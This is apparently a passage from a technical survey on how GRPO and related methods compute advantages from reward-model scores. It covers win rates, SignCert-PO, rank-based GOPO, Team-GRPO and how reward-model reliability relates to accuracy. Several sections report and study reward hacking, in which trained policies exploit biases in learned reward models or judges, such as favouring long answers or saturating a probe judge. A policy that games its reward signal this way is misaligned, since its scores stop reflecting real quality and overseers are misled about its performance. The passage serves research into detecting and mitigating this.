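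Win rates still amplify small score differences, but they do so when scores are converted to ranks, before the division by the standard deviation. If eight images have different scores, the win rates computed from those scores are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, whether the scores span ten points or a thousandth of a point. Every such group therefore has the same standard deviation, and its best image gets an advantage of 1.43. With two answers per prompt, GRPO's advantages on raw scores also depend only on which answer scores higher.

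An image that scores far above the other seven can get an advantage of up to 2.47 with raw scores, but 1.43 with win rates. Using win rates therefore reduces what the policy gains from an extreme image, which might explain why the darkening weakened.

A judge that compares pairs of images can also give less consistent verdicts when the images are nearly equal. If all 28 comparisons in a group of eight were coin flips, the squared deviations of the win rates would add up, on average, to a third of their sum in a clearly ordered group. With centring alone, the coin-flip group would count for a third as much as the ordered one, whereas dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups the same weight.

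Neither form protects against a consistent bias, such as a judge that always chooses the darker of two nearly equal images. In the test with reversed verdicts, the UniGenBench score fell by only 1.54 points, but that test covers random errors, not consistent bias. Win rates also remove one warning sign of reward hacking, a rising average reward, because the average win rate in a group without ties is always one half.

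### Advantages that a small change would reverse

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to identify the answers whose advantages are least trustworthy. A reward model usually turns an answer into a list of numerical features $h_i$ and computes the score as $w\cdot h_i+b$, where $w$ is a list of weights. Changing the weights by $\delta$ changes the centred advantage by $\delta\cdot(h_i-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature list. The change with the most effect for its size points along $h_i-\bar h$, so the smallest change that can reverse the sign of the advantage has length

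$$\Delta_i=\frac{|A_i|}{\|h_i-\bar h\|}.$$

When an answer's $\Delta_i$ is small, a slight change to the reward model would flip the sign of its advantage and reverse the optimizer's update for that answer. SignCert-PO multiplies each centred advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_i$, which gives the least favourable advantage that any change of length $\epsilon$ to the reward model could produce.

For example, the best answers to prompts A and B in the first worked example have centred advantages of 0.01 and 1. If both answers lie at a distance of 1 from their group's average features and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the method reduces these advantages to −0.09 and 0.9. GRPO would give the two answers equal advantages, even though the same small change in the weights would make A's advantage negative.

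In the experiments, a larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment. It labelled the training data for a smaller reward model, whose scores were used to train the policy. The baseline was Dr. GRPO, which does not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table gives the share of the final policy's answers that the gold model rated above a reference answer.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
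|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

The largest gain was for Pythia 1B, whose reward model lost accuracy fastest as the policy changed. Dr. GRPO's win rate peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO finished at 60.0%. Even stopped at its peak, Dr. GRPO would have scored lower than SignCert-PO, so the new weights did more than slow training down.

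Fragile advantages are not always biased, and a reward model that strongly favours long answers may give them large advantages that are hard to reverse. The method mainly reduced the weight of answers with small advantages, while the distance between features varied much less. A version that used only the size of the advantage reached 54.3% with Pythia 1B, achieving most of the full method's gain. This suggests that much of the exploitation came from small score differences, even though Ono and colleagues did not train with GRPO's division, which would enlarge them. The result is the best indirect evidence that the division would make a learned reward model easier to exploit.

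SignCert-PO also has practical limits. The team chose the settings using the gold model, which real developers do not have. With a very weak KL penalty, the gold model's scores collapsed under both methods. When the small reward model had overfitted after training on 20 times as many preference pairs, all six SignCert-PO settings ended 8 to 21 points below Dr. GRPO.

### Exploitation without the division

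*Pref-GRPO* argues that shrinking or clipping the advantages slows the exploitation of a bias, but the biased answers still get higher scores. The Dr. GRPO results support this argument. On the instruction-following task, training without dividing by the standard deviation left both policies worse than before reinforcement learning. One of Pythia 1B's final summaries consisted of disconnected phrases separated by slashes.

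In ALFWorld, by contrast, no longer dividing by the group's standard deviation was enough to stop the policy from exploiting the bonus. The raw bonus was at most a hundredth of the reward for success, so the undivided reward always favoured solving the task. A reward model doesn't guarantee that the better answer gets the higher reward. If it scores a poor long answer well above a good short one, subtracting the group mean leaves that gap unchanged.

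With a KL penalty in the loss, removing the division can also limit how far exploitation goes. In the length example, long answers score 0.2 higher than equally good short ones. With centring alone and a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.04, the best policy for the prompt multiplies the odds of a long answer against an equally good short one by $e^{0.2/0.04}$, or about 148. If the centred rewards are also divided by a fixed 0.112, the narrow prompt's standard deviation, the factor is about $e^{45}$. If $\beta$ is zero, this limit disappears and removing the division only changes the speed of exploitation.

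Reward curves cannot show whether dividing by the group's standard deviation helps or harms. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that removing this division led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward on open-ended tasks with graded scores, but a policy can also earn a higher reward by exploiting a bias in the scores.

No study appears to have measured directly how much of a learned length or style bias comes from low-variance groups. One could take a reward model with a known preference for long answers, sort the prompts by reward variance, and measure how strongly length predicts the advantage at each level. Training with and without division by the standard deviation, at matched update sizes, would show whether low-variance prompts cause answers to grow longer. An independent judge that ignores length would have to check whether the longer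 answers were better.

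## Which reward-model properties matter under each method

A reward-model bias that does little harm when a method only centres the rewards can dominate training when GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. Each way of computing advantages uses some properties of the scores and cancels the rest, so a reward model can suit one method and not another.

### What each method uses

One can test whether a property matters by changing it, holding the others fixed, and checking whether the advantages change. The table shows the results for six methods. The rank-based method replaces each score with its position in the group, and "two-sample" means GRPO with two answers per prompt.

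| Method | Overall scale | Differences in spread between prompts | Relative gaps within a prompt | Order within a prompt | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | Changes update size and the balance with a KL penalty | Set each prompt's weight | Matter | Matters | Matters most on prompts with a wide spread |
| Globally scaled | Cancels | Set each prompt's weight | Matter | Matters | Matters most on prompts with a wide spread |
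| Batch-normalized | Cancels | Set each prompt's weight | Matter | Matters | Matters most on prompts with a wide spread |
| Group-normalized | Cancels | Cancel, except through $\varepsilon$ and exact ties | Matter | Matters | Matters equally on every prompt |
| Rank-based | Cancels | Cancel | Cancel | Matters | Matters equally on every prompt, through order alone |
| Two-sample normalized | Cancels | Cancel, except through $\varepsilon$ and exact ties | Do not exist, as there is only one gap | Matters | Matters equally on every prompt, through order alone |

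The methods differ most in how they treat differences in reward spread between prompts. With centring, global scaling or batch normalization, a prompt's weight grows with its reward variance, which helps explain why reward variance predicted proxy gain so well in Razin and colleagues' RLOO runs. Under GRPO, a reward model with widely spread scores has no advantage over one with the same order and relative gaps on a narrower scale, unless the narrower scale brings $s$ close to $\varepsilon$.

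Differences in reward spread between prompts are useful under centring only if they reflect how much the choice of answer matters. A Bradley-Terry gap instead measures how consistently people prefer one answer to another. Nearly everyone prefers a recipe without spelling mistakes, so the gap is wide even though little depends on the choice. If people split evenly over two answers to a medical question, one of them dangerous, the gap is close to zero. Centring therefore gives the recipe far more weight than the medical question, and GRPO gives them equal weight, although the medical question matters more.

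None of the six methods uses the absolute level of the scores. *Smooth Operator* (Jiao, Lv and colleagues, 2026) does use it, in training vision-language models to estimate depths, distances and sizes in 3D scenes, a task where the level has a meaning. An estimate with squared error $e$ gets a reward of $2/(1+\exp(ke))$, which is 1 for a perfect estimate, and $k$ rises from 1 to 100 during training. The method then multiplies each group-normalized advantage by a power of this reward, so a group of poor estimates has little influence even if some are better than others. This would not work with an ordinary reward model, because Bradley-Terry training leaves the level of each prompt's scores arbitrary.

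### Outliers and ranking mistakes

Group normalization preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between scores within a prompt, so a single extreme score can change every advantage in the group. If four answers score 0, 1, 2 and 3, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16. If the best answer scores 30 instead of 3, the advantages become −0.57, −0.50, −0.43 and 1.50. The order is the same, but GRPO now makes the second-best answer less likely. Centring alone would have that effect, but dividing by the standard deviation also shrinks the gaps between the other three answers' advantages from 0.77 to 0.07.

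Ono and colleagues give an exact formula for finding fragile advantages, but it holds only for Dr. GRPO, which omits GRPO's divisor. For GRPO, they offer an approximation that takes more computation. The approximation seems unnecessary, because the divisor is always positive and so doesn't affect the point at which an advantage changes sign.

Under GRPO, the harm from a ranking error depends on which answers the reward model swaps. If it swaps the answers that should score 2 and 3, GRPO still reinforces both, but if it swaps those that should score 0 and 3, GRPO reinforces the worst answer and penalizes the best. An accuracy figure counts the two mistakes equally. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, argues that GRPO depends on ranking the answers in a group correctly, but it overstates the point a little when it says that any reversed pair misleads the policy.

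### From reliability to accuracy

Benchmarks usually report accuracy, but the harm from random errors under GRPO depends on reliability. If quality and score are jointly normal within a prompt, a formula relates accuracy to reliability. This assumption is only illustrative, since real scores can be skewed or clustered.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between quality and score. If the error is independent of quality, $\rho^2$ equals the reliability $R$. For two answers, let $U$ be the difference in quality and $V$ the difference in score, each rescaled to have variance 1. These differences also have correlation $\rho$, so

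$$V=\rho\,U+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;W,$$

where $W$ is a standard normal variable independent of $U$. The point $(U,W)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. $U$ and $V$ are both positive for directions that span an angle of $\pi/2+\arcsin\rho$, and both negative over an equal angle on the opposite side. Dividing the two angles by the full circle gives the probability that the reward model orders the pair correctly:

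$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{2(\pi/2+\arcsin\rho)}{2\pi}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\sqrt R}{\pi}.$$

The last column of the next table uses the earlier result that, in large groups, independent errors shrink GRPO's expected update by a factor of $\sqrt R$.

| Reliability | Pairwise accuracy | GRPO's expected update, relative to error-free scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 57% | 22% |
| 0.20 | 65% | 45% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 71% |
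| 0.80 | 85% | 89% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 99% |

At 65% accuracy, four fifths of the score variance is error under these assumptions. The reward models that Razin and colleagues trained correctly ranked 58.7% to 66.0% of pairs of the policy's own outputs, with ArmoRM's rankings treated as correct. By this formula, the models' reliability would be 0.07 to 0.23.

Accuracy also depends on the size of the gap. If two scores differ by $d$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the prompt's scores, the same assumptions give

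$$P(\text{order is correct}\mid d)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{R}{2(1-R)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a reliability of 0.2, the order is correct 51% of the time for a gap of $0.1\sigma$, 64% for a gap of $\sigma$ and 86% for a gap of $3\sigma$. Even very noisy scores therefore contain information about which comparisons to trust.

### Training on ranks alone

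Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, propose to discard the gaps. They argue that a reward model trained on pairwise preferences is better at telling which answer is better than at measuring by how much. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), gives the best answer an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly in between:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{rank}}=2-\frac{4(k_i-1)}{G-1},$$

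where $k_i$ is the answer's rank, counting from 1 for the best. The next table compares this with GRPO for three groups of four answers.

| Scores | GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1.16, −0.39, 0.39, 1.16 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 30 | −0.57, −0.50, −0.43, 1.50 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 |
| 0, 2.99, 3, 3.01 | −1.50, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 |

Ranks help in the second group if the score of 30 is a mistake. The protection grows with group size, because a GRPO advantage can reach 7.9 in a group of 64, while GOPO's never exceeds 2. If the answer really is exceptional, ranks discard that information. *HumorGen* (2026), a paper on training models to write jokes, at first kept ordinary normalization for this reason. Its jokes had Elo ratings, which come from pairwise contests, and a few jokes rated far above the rest.

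In the third group, three answers are almost equally good, yet GOPO penalizes one of them and gives another the maximum advantage. In a group of eight with one bad answer and seven nearly equal ones, two thirds of the total squared advantage depends on the order of the seven. GRPO gives almost no weight to their order. If the scores tie exactly, GOPO's formula still assigns different ranks, so the order is arbitrary unless the software averages the ranks of tied answers.

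When all the scores in a group are close together, GRPO also magnifies the small gaps, so replacing scores with ranks does little extra harm. Ranks do the most harm relative to GRPO when a group has both large and tiny gaps, because they discard the difference between those gaps, which GRPO keeps.

A Bradley-Terry reward model's training loss determines the gaps between its rewards, and those gaps become misleading if the model is badly calibrated on the policy's answers. But the order of the rewards is also least certain when they are nearly tied, so poor calibration is a weak reason to trust the order over the gaps in those cases.

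### Results with Qwen3 models

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and to answer chat prompts. They sampled eight answers per prompt and scored them with public reward models. GPT-5 compared the answers of the GOPO and GRPO policies on five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the policy that did better on most of them won.

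The second column below shows GOPO's win rate averaged over checkpoints at equal numbers of training steps, with a sampling temperature of 0.5. For the third column, Choi and colleagues stopped GOPO when it reached GRPO's best validation reward and compared it with the final GRPO policy.

| Task and policy | Win rate at equal steps | Win rate at equal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.7B | 55% | 52% |
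| Summaries, 4B | 53% | 50% |
| Summaries, 8B | 57% | 52% |
| Chat, 1.7B | 51% | – |
| Chat, 4B | 53% | 52% |
| Chat, 8B | 53% | 53% |

GOPO's main benefit over GRPO seems to be speed. It reached GRPO's best reward in about half as many steps, but its answers at that point were hardly better. On IFEval, a program-scored test of instruction following, the best GOPO checkpoint of the 1.7B model beat the best GRPO checkpoint and came earlier in training.

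Some of that speed probably comes from larger updates. Choi and colleagues prove that, for given advantages and uncorrelated log-probability gradients, the squared size of the random part of the gradient is proportional to the average squared advantage. GRPO's average is 1 if $s$ uses $G$ in the denominator, so the ratio of GOPO to GRPO is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}.$$

For eight answers, the ratio is 1.71, which makes this part of the gradient 31% longer. If $s$ uses $G-1$ instead of $G$, the ratio is 1.96 and the gradient is 40% longer. With two answers, both methods keep only the sign of the gap, so GOPO is GRPO with larger advantages, twice as large if $s$ uses $G$.

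GOPO's advantages are larger because they run from 2 to −2, not because they are based on ranks. *HumorGen* also tested ranks, but spaced them from 1 to −1, which gave a standard deviation of 0.60, compared with 1 for ordinary normalization and 1.31 for GOPO with eight answers. For a large group of normally distributed scores, ranks and scores have a correlation of 0.98, so GOPO's advantages would be almost proportional to GRPO's.

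If progress were proportional to the size of the update, a 31% to 40% increase would reduce the number of steps by 24% to 29%, roughly half the reported reduction. Under Adam, the increase would affect the size of each step less, but it would still strengthen the reward relative to the KL penalty. The KL divergence from the starting policy did rise faster with GOPO. Choi and colleagues used one learning rate, $10^{-6}$, and did not rerun GRPO with larger advantages, so their results do not separate the effects of ranks and scale. Setting the end points to ±1.53 for groups of eight would make the average squared advantage 1 and allow a fair test.

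### Rewards that depend on the group

GOPO has another property that GRPO lacks. An answer's rank depends on how many answers in the group beat it, so its average advantage is

$$\mathbb E[A^{\mathrm{rank}}\mid y]=4\left(\frac12-P(\text{another of the policy's answers beats }y)\right),$$

provided exact ties are rare or their order is random. This does not depend on the group size. GOPO therefore points in the same average direction as two-sample GRPO however many answers it samples. In the earlier example with scores of 0, 1 and 10, GOPO would reinforce the middle answer even in a very large group, while GRPO would eventually penalize it.

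The average rank advantage in a group is always zero, so no policy can raise it. The policy instead competes with its own current answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* analyses this kind of reward in general, including win rates and bonuses for answers that differ from the others. With such a reward, changing one answer also changes the rewards of the other answers in its group. Let $\mathrm{own}(y)$ be the average reward of answer $y$ and $\mathrm{ext}(y)$ the average total reward of the other answers when $y$ is in the group. The expected update is proportional to

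$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\mathrm{own}(y)+\alpha\,\mathrm{ext}(y)\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big].$$

To raise the group's average reward, $\alpha$ must be 1. Subtracting the group's mean makes $\alpha$ equal to $-1/(G-1)$, so an answer's advantage increases when it lowers the rewards of the others. If the reward depends only on the answer itself, $\mathrm{ext}$ is constant and this incentive disappears.

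For a bonus based on the distance between pairs of answers, centring keeps only $(G-2)/(2(G-1))$ of the correct weight in a group of $G$ answers. This fraction is zero with two answers, a third with four and 43% with eight. Tripling the bonus would correct the weight for groups of four. No multiplier corrects the weighting if the reward is quality times distance, as in the DARLING reward from Li, Zhang and colleagues, although the loss is small in large groups. In an exact calculation for this reward, centring reached 83% of the best attainable value with two answers and 96% with eight.

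The proposed correction, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's average reward:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{team}}=R(\mathcal G)-\frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\mathcal G\setminus\{y_i\}),$$

where $R$ is the total reward of a set of answers. (With two answers, the method replaces the second term with a separate estimate, because a single answer has no distance to measure.) The team trained Qwen3.5-9B with both methods. On GlobalOpinionQA, the policy had to reproduce the distribution of survey answers in a given country. On NoveltyBench, the reward was a learned quality score increased in proportion to the answer's distance from the others. "GRPO" in this table means centring without the division.

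| Measure | Answers per prompt | Untrained | GRPO | Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on survey answers | 2 | 0.197 | 0.491 | 0.081 |
| Squared error on survey answers | 8 | 0.197 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| Distinct answers out of ten | 2 | 4.33 | 2.65 | 4.56 |
| Distinct answers out of ten | 8 | 4.33 | 3.51 | 4.55 |
| Quality of the first answer | 2 | 7.58 | 9.04 | 8.51 |

With two answers per prompt, GRPO collapsed onto the most common survey answer. Dividing by the standard deviation did not help, and the error was 0.508. On NoveltyBench, GRPO raised the quality of single answers more than Team-GRPO did, so the quality score was not the problem there. A more accurate reward model would not have fixed the loss of diversity.

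### How well these properties predict results

Few studies have compared several reward models by the policies they produce under GRPO. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did so in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 science questions, with four answers per question, and changed only the judge, which checked each answer against a list of criteria. Most of the judges were probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They used the F1 score to measure how well each judge agreed with GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers, and they also used GPT-4o to grade the final policies.

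| Judge | F1 on fixed answers | Policy's final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model writing its verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The judge with the highest F1 produced the worst trained policy, and the judge with the lowest F1 produced the second best. Each run used one random seed and 100 test questions, so only the gap between the 1.7B and 8B probes is clear, although their confidence intervals still touch.

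Xie and colleagues examined eight groups per judge late in training and found that the 8B probe gave nearly the same score to every answer in a group. They suggest that this left GRPO too little variation to learn from. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which restores the size of small gaps, and the $\varepsilon$ added to the divisor is only $10^{-6}$ by default in verl, the software they used. More likely, the remaining gaps were unreliable. The 8B probe's scores had saturated near the maximum, while GPT-4o gave the final policy only 0.506, so the policy may have learned to exploit the probe. In that case, the lack of variation would be a result of training rather than the reason for the low GPT-4o score.

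In a larger study, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies with 13 reward models each, mostly using RLOO. The rank correlation between reward-model accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. They report similar results with GRPO. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on the training prompts.

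They also tried a version of accuracy that ignores a ranking mistake if the worse answer scores below the policy's average. Such an answer gets a negative advantage anyway, so the mistake should do little harm. This version usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4. Dividing by $s$ does not change the sign of an advantage, so the same reasoning applies to GRPO. With ranks, the cut-off would be the median score.

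Some reward-model mistakes can help the policy reach the best answer. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a much more common answer has 0.8 and everything else has −1. Under the plain objective, the policy first moves to the common answer and can stall there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the common answer −1 lets the policy move straight to the best one. Dividing by $s$ might shorten the stall, because it raises the best answer's advantage from 0.175 to 2.47 in a group with seven common answers and one best answer.

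Shang and colleagues found such stalls with GRPO too. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once (one constraint, for example, was to start the response with a verb). If one constraint was much easier at first, giving half a point for each could make the policy learn only the easy one, while a reward for satisfying both could teach it both.

The evidence from PPO is no stronger. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments, eight strong reward models from the policy's own lineage had benchmark scores between 55.5 and 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. For the narrower task of judging answers for individual users, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate more strongly with PPO and best-of-N results than those of other benchmarks.

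### What an evaluation should report

No study appears to have measured reliability or tie rates for many learned reward models and correlated them with results after GRPO. Judging from the algebra, the most useful figure is accuracy on the policy's own answers to the training prompts, broken down by prompt because an average can mislead. If half the prompts have a reliability of 0.99 and half 0.20, average accuracy is about 81% in the normal model, although the unreliable half supplies half of GRPO's total squared advantage.

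These measurements should continue as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked all 25,600 answers sampled in each GRPO run against an answer key. Its reward ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than the alternative did at every level of difficulty. But the better ranking affected only a minority of updates, because it can help only in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. The share of such groups should therefore also be reported.

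To estimate the error variance $\tau^2$ without human labels, one can score reworded or reformatted versions of one answer, as Zheng and colleagues did with travel plans, and measure how much the scores vary. This estimate misses any bias that affects all the versions alike, such as a preference for long answers.

The tie rate should count exact ties separately from near-ties, and note how many groups have an $s$ close to $\varepsilon$.

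Reward variance is hard to interpret without normalization. One can subtract each prompt's mean reward, which is arbitrary, and then divide all the centred scores by their overall standard deviation. The average variance is then 1 for every reward model, and only the differences in variance between prompts remain. Developers could sort the prompts by this variance and report the reward model's accuracy at each level. If accuracy falls to 50% where the variance is lowest, GRPO will amplify noise there. If accuracy stays the same, the reward model is probably using a narrower scale on those prompts, and GRPO corrects for this when it divides by each prompt's standard deviation.
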